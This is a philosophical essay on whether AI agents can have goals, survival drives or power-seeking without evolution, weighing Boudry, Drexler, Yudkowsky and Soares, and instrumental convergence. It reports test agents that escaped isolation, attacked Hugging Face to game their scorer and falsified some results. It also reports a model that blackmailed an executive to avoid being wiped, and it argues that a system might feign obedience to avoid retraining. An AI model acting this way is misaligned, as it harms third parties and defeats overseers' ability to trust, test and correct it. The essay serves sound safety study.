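Unlike the player and the mimic, an agent with fixed weights could pass such a test, because it can read the news as text. But passing would be weaker evidence of a goal in the agent than in the rat, since the agent could be imitating engineers it has read about who dropped a project nobody needed. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing the agent in invented situations unlike anything in its training text.

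Failure would also be hard to interpret. An agent might keep repairing the unwanted program because nobody had withdrawn the instruction, and a conscientious volunteer might keep pressing the green-light key for the same reason. Researchers would therefore need to find out whether the agent originally valued a useful program or just a completed task.

### The motive for a break-in

Investigators had to identify the motives of real AI agents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. Each agent had to use a specified weakness to attack a particular target and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the weakness did not allow the attack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on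 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined why they did it. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, where they had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. The transcripts recorded each agent's actions and its chain of thought, which is text that a model writes while working out what to do. METR concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer, and that stealing solutions seemed to matter less to them.

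Some of the evidence came from the reasons the agents wrote down. The investigators had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or passwords | 66 |
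| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly as many agents were interested in solutions as in the scorer, so these totals alone do not show which motive was stronger. The AI systems also picked out a main motive for each agent, which was understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR warns that it did not have time to check these classifications in detail and that the two motives were often hard to separate.

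The agents' situation provides better evidence. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a proper solution. They had also worked out how to produce the data they were supposed to bring back, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting it the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the data. Given their mistaken belief, their efforts make sense as an attempt to get a passing score. The real scoring system alone would not explain those efforts.

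One incident resembles a devaluation test. An agent that coordinated much of the others' work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software the agents had to attack. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the break-in. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, and METR says the agent may simply have used up its budget. The whole attack also declined when it produced nothing useful about the scorer, but many of the agents had stopped running by then. A proper experiment would have compared these agents with others that kept running and still had reason to hope for a connection.

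In a separate project, an agent prepared a way to gather information about the scorer. It estimated that this would probably bring little benefit and might make it fail its own task. It cancelled the plan minutes before submitting its work, which is what we would expect if it was weighing the information against a goal of passing.

Agents often had no clear idea of how attacking Hugging Face would help them and hoped only to find something interesting. Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances. One with a large budget left wrote that ending its run would give up its own chance but help the team. Other agents urged it to do so, and it agreed, reasoning "Sacrifice rational." These agents took on goals from others that had no authority over them, much as the volunteer takes one on from a psychologist she has just met. Their willingness to help also makes it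 harder to explain everything they did by a single wish to pass the test.

An agent's chain of thought is good evidence of its reasons when it fits the messages the agent sent and the actions it took, and the investigators could compare them. Detectives treat a burglar's diary the same way, checking it against what he took and left behind. A critic could object that a model might write down reasons that had nothing to do with its actions, and some agents also tampered with the records of what they did. METR found false results in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them in small-scale tests. But the agents did not seem interested in manipulating their chains of thought.

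METR considered the agents' training only for side questions, such as why they seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. It suggested that they might have learned this from reinforcement learning. So METR used training history to explain a feature of the agents' behaviour, but did not need it to decide whether they had motives. A critic can fairly say that METR used "motive" loosely, because it had a practical question to answer and did not need a theory of desire. But the critic then has to explain how this loose sense differs from the one in which a burglar has a motive.

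### Whether it matters that the volunteer's capacity evolved

The critic might accept that the volunteer has the goal of pressing the key but still deny that the agent has the goal of fixing the program. The critic's reason would be that natural selection shaped the brain the volunteer uses to understand and follow the instruction, while the agent's ability to follow instructions comes from training.

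A critic who gives this reply moves the etiological condition from goals to the mechanism that forms them, and so concedes that a goal can be real even if it is seconds old and nothing has ever selected it. The critic can then no longer object that nothing selected the agent's goal of fixing this program. Millikan's derived functions would cover both the person's goal and the agent's if training gave the agent's instruction-following a function.

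The critic also has to say which part of the volunteer's capacity evolved. At most, natural selection favoured brains that could learn a language and learn to cooperate, rather than people who obeyed a psychologist's request in English. The volunteer learned English as a child, and other people's reactions taught her when to do as they asked. The biologist Ernst Mayr attributed such cases, and most complex animal behaviour, to an "open program", a set of inherited instructions that experience can modify. Okasha regards the idea of a genetic program as at best a metaphor, because what genes do depends so much on their surroundings. On either view, the volunteer's ability to follow instructions comes partly from selection and partly from learning.

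If the learned part of a person's capacity to take on goals helps make it the right kind of capacity, the critic has to consider whether training could do the same for the agent's. If only the evolved part counts, the critic is again requiring that natural selection shaped the system that does the learning, and no example of an ordinary person following instructions can refute that requirement.

The usual reason for requiring natural selection is that it sets a standard of success, but an instruction also sets one. A volunteer asked to respond when a light comes on has made a mistake if she does nothing, and an agent asked to fix a crashing program has failed if the program still crashes. A teleosemanticist can reply that an instruction sets a standard only for someone who understands it, and that understanding depends on the right history. To exclude the agent on these grounds, the critic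 would have to show that training can't make a model's internal states represent the world.

A condition on the mechanism is also met or not met regardless of what the agent does. Suppose two copies of the agent are asked to fix the program, and one starts testing repairs while the other writes a poem. They have the same training, so a critic who requires an evolved mechanism must say that neither has a goal. The engineer still needs to know which copy is trying to fix the program, and can find out only by looking at what each is doing now.

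## Future AI said to lack drives because it did not evolve

Some people accept that an AI agent can pursue a task but doubt that even a far more capable one would seek power or try to survive. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in the philosopher Maarten Boudry's *The Selfish Machine* (2025), reasons that AI systems never went through natural selection and so "did not need to evolve a survival instinct".

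The argument that future AI will lack drives because it did not evolve can be predictive or constitutive. In the predictive version, natural selection explains why animals cling to life and compete for power, so a system that did not evolve will probably lack those particular drives. The constitutive version is that a system that did not evolve cannot have goals at all, and only this version imposes an etiological condition.

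### Breeding AI like dogs

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, the academic paper behind Boudry's essay, respond to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI. The biologist Richard Lewontin had set three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit them. Hendrycks thinks competing AI products meet all three, and he expects selection to make them selfish and hungry for power, as it has made many animals. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may count as natural selection in this minimal sense, but deny that selfishness follows:

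1. Blind natural selection tends to produce selfish animals, because a drive to survive and gather resources usually helps an animal leave descendants.
2. When people control reproduction, they select for the traits they want. Breeders made many dogs gentle by not breeding from aggressive ones.
3. People decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release, and they mostly want obedient ones.
4. Therefore, competition between AI companies is not a good reason to expect selfish AI.

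They use history to predict that selfish and power-hungry AI will not emerge "by default" if intelligent agents mainly steer its evolution. They also think an AI system that understood its own situation could be an agent in nearly the full sense that people are, even if it had never evolved in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous, since an army could breed it to kill. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in his 2026 essay *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a breeder who misjudged a puppy risked little harm and could try again with the next litter.

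### What training selects for

The engineer Eric Drexler (2026), in *The Resource Frame*, reaches a similar conclusion from the way developers train AI. He first published the essay in November 2025 as *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. His argument runs as follows:

1. What a process selects for determines which features last.
2. Evolution selected whole organisms. Those that failed to stay alive left no descendants, so survival came to shape everything about the rest.
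3. AI developers select weights, network designs and training methods for how well they perform tasks. Whether a particular system continues to exist is not part of the score.
4. Therefore, training does not by default give AI systems a basic drive to survive.

The original title suggests that AI systems have no goals, but Drexler says in the revised essay that they can and do behave in goal-directed ways. His claim, which is also a prediction, is only that "foundational survival drives don't emerge by default from current ML [machine learning] development".

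Drexler grants that a system could pick up something like a survival drive in another way. Language models learn patterns from text by people who want to live and get ahead, and they can reproduce those patterns in the right context. He thinks developers can change such learned patterns more easily than a basic drive. The same distinction applies to people, as the stamp collector could give up stamps more easily than food, so it does not hold machines to a special standard.

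### The same prediction for people and animals

Boudry also uses evolutionary history to predict what people want. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an essay for the website Human Progress, he says people pursue status, sex, safety, food and friendship because these things tended to help their ancestors reproduce. He points out that cattle still kick when distressed, even after thousands of years of breeding for docility. He would also expect intelligent aliens to be dangerous, because they would almost certainly have evolved.

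The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined a walled park in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners get to reproduce. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems with such a past might strive for dominance and fight anyone who tried to switch them off. Their prediction depends on the kind of selection, not on whether the creature is an animal or a machine, so it involves no double standard.

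Predictions based on evolutionary history can also fail in the same way for humans and AI. Nobody could have predicted the stamp collector's goal from human evolution, because she learned it. Training could likewise give an AI system a survival drive that nobody would expect, given that the system did not evolve.

People who fear AI can misuse evolution too. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told the World Economic Forum that four billion years of evolution show that anything that wants to survive learns to lie. Even if this were true of animals, it would be weak evidence about systems that did not evolve.

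### Interests that depend on replication

*What Does AI Want?* also contains an argument closer to the constitutive version. Müller and colleagues had written that AI systems already learn to deceive during training. Boudry replies that the systems only appear to deceive:

1. Deception serves some interest of the deceiver.
2. Genes have interests, although they have no intentions, because their effects help determine how common they become.
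3. Whether a deployed language model fools anyone makes no difference to how far it spreads, and it has no conscious intentions either.
4. Therefore, the model has no interest for deception to serve, and it does not really deceive.

Boudry's claim that genes have interests "in virtue of a real feedback loop of differential replication" makes replication part of what it is to have an interest, at least for things without conscious intentions. Elsewhere in the essay, he argues only that we cannot assume drives like ours will "come along for the ride" when AI becomes superintelligent, which is a prediction. He also distinguishes two senses of "goal". Evolved creatures have lasting drives tied to a sense of self, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context. Apart from the word "evolved", this distinction describes what a system is like now, and a machine could in principle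 have lasting drives tied to a sense of self without having evolved.

For his argument about interests to count against machine goals, Boudry would need to show that goals require interests of this kind, and human cases make that difficult. A childless man of eighty with no living relatives who cheats at cards is deceiving the other players and trying to win, even though getting caught would no longer affect the spread of his genes. Boudry could answer that the man cheats intentionally, but then deception does not require replication. Or he could answer that the man's brain evolved, but that moves the condition from the act to the mechanism behind it. He would then have to ask what kind of selection produced the language model, rather than what the model stands to gain now.

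Boudry's own work suggests that AI models do undergo some selection. He and Friederich treat AI development as a form of domestication, and his *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that deception lowers a model's fitness because AI companies retrain models that deceive. If so, whether a model deceives affects which models come next. Boudry would therefore have to say that only blind selection can create interests. But sheepdogs want to herd, and breeders did much to shape that desire. He could answer that breeders only modified drives that dogs had inherited from wolves, while AI developers had no such drives to start from. But even if every drive in nature began with blind selection, that would not show that only blind selection can produce drives.

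### Survival as a means to an end

In the same essay on brooms, Boudry claims that a desire for self-preservation or dominance can come only from direct programming or from "thousands of generations of blind selection". This is stronger than Drexler's claim about defaults, but it is still about what causes the desire. If programmers could create such a desire directly, an evolutionary past is not part of what the desire is.

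Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom described another possible cause, instrumental convergence. A robot that wants only to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not fetch coffee afterwards. Money, information and power are also useful for many goals, so many agents would have reason to seek them. This reasoning does not depend on an agent's ancestry. Even if the collector had no instinctive fear of death, she would need to stay alive to find her last four stamps. Boudry and Friederich leave this argument outside the scope of their paper, so their conclusion about natural selection does not refute it.

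Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that power would help many agents to the claim that many agents will pursue it. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To cause a catastrophe, AI systems would have to want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

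Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the argument with mathematics. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. If we know nothing about its values, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so the probability that it prefers to keep running is 3/4. With 99 outcomes available to a running agent, the probability would be 99/100.

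Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. If Dreamland contains nine states and the agent has three outcomes outside it, the same reasoning gives a probability of 9/12, or 3/4, that the agent will choose Dreamland. A sophisticated agent would probably regard all nine states as much the same, so counting outcomes is a poor guide to what it will do. Developers also do not choose an AI system's values at random.

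Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the argument. He proves that power is, in a precise sense, a convergent goal for agents that maximise expected utility, but also that we often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they offer unless we know something about its goals. He thinks the argument is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

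Boudry's main answer to instrumental convergence is that an AI system's goals can be limited. A chess program tries to win the current game, but no chess program resists when someone unplugs it just before checkmate. He suggests that developers make every goal subject to further instructions and never reward an action that resists shutdown. The chess example is weak because a chess program has information only about the board and cannot consider its own power supply. The reward proposal is more useful, but developers would still have to check whether the trained system kept to those limits in new situations.

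Drexler accepts instrumental convergence for systems that act on final goals, which are goals pursued for their own sake, but he denies that every intelligent system must act on such goals. The disagreement is therefore about which systems people will build, and the fact that AI did not evolve does not settle it.

Some AI systems have already appeared to protect themselves. In one simulation, Anthropic's model Claude managed a fictional company's email, found that an executive planned to wipe it that afternoon, and threatened to reveal his affair. Boudry thinks the model was continuing a story, since the prompt strongly suggested blackmail and included colleagues who mourned the coming shutdown. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, also denies that such systems have a survival instinct, but argues that they behave this way because they pursue goals, have tools and understand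 their situation. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but the experiments have significant weaknesses. They covered only models available up to mid-2025.

The competing explanations predict different behaviour. A system that values survival only as a means should accept shutdown when that would serve its goal, as one of the OpenAI agents did when it agreed to end its run to help the others. A system playing a character should stop protecting itself when the story no longer requires it. Researchers can test these predictions without knowing whether the system evolved.

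### Training that rewards persistence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training alone could produce lasting drives. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider an AI system that has to find a cure for ageing. It would probably need to plan, decide what to learn, run experiments and keep going when they failed. If developers reward success on such problems, they will tend to get systems that persist.

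Yudkowsky and Soares base this partly on human evolution. People who kept trying to make a sharper axe did better than people who lazed by the water. Humans could have evolved a single desire for descendants, but they evolved separate desires for things such as hot meals, and much later they invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to go wrong in a similar way, by producing drives that help a system succeed in training but differ from what its developers wanted. They do not think the system needs human feelings, since the chess computer Deep Blue won without any passion for chess.

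Soares makes the connection with goals explicit in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense: roughly, a system wants an outcome if it keeps finding ways around obstacles to it. A critic cannot refute this by pointing out that the system never evolved, because the claim is about behaviour.

Drexler answers that persistence within a task need not lead to a lasting drive. Training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all. He proposes that some AI systems draft plans, people choose among them, and other systems carry out limited tasks with limited resources. In his view, people who expect dangerous agents must show that every sufficiently capable system would become one, whereas he need only show that some safe designs exist. But Joseph Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad sets out, claims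 only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power. Safe designs would not prevent this if other developers built something different.

Boudry relies more on continued selection by developers. If AI companies retrain systems that behave badly, he expects later systems to be better aligned. Retraining could reduce persistence in harmful pursuits as well as deception, provided the companies notice the problem. Boudry and Friederich consider whether a system might hide its motives to get through selection, but object that only an already selfish system would do so. But an unselfish system could have the same reason to hide its motives. If it cared only about making paperclips, for instance, it might pretend to be obedient so that nobody changed its goal and reduced the number of paperclips. To reject this reply, Boudry and Friederich would have to answer the argument from instrumental convergence,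 which their paper leaves aside.

### Harm without goals in the strict sense

Denying that a system has "goals" does not make it less dangerous. Boudry partly agrees. He says that a virus can do great damage without wanting to kill anyone, and that today's AI agents should be kept away from people's bank accounts because their role-play can have the same effects as deception. But he doubts that self-replicating AI would end the world, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and defenders would have AI too. Müller and colleagues think deception gives a system leverage over people whether the deception came from evolution or training, and they worry that it could help systems gain the ability to replicate.

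In *There is only one goal or drive*, Freestone holds that self-perpetuation is the only real goal but still thinks AI researchers are right to worry. Drexler also expects serious harm from AI, but he is more concerned about systems that please people in ways that damage their judgement and independence. Social media algorithms have no goals of their own, but they already cause harm by doing what companies designed them to do.

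How a system organises its behaviour still affects the risk. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. An erratic system with no goals could meet that definition, but they concentrate on systems that seek power because it is much harder to recover control of a system that resists correction. Evidence that a system cannot pursue an outcome persistently would therefore be reassuring. Its not having evolved would be reassuring only if that made such persistence less likely.

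*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* takes the opposite view, that computers cannot be an existential threat unless they can replicate themselves without human help. But a machine could gain great power without replicating itself, because people can copy it and give it access to money, weapons or infrastructure. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no evolutionary past.
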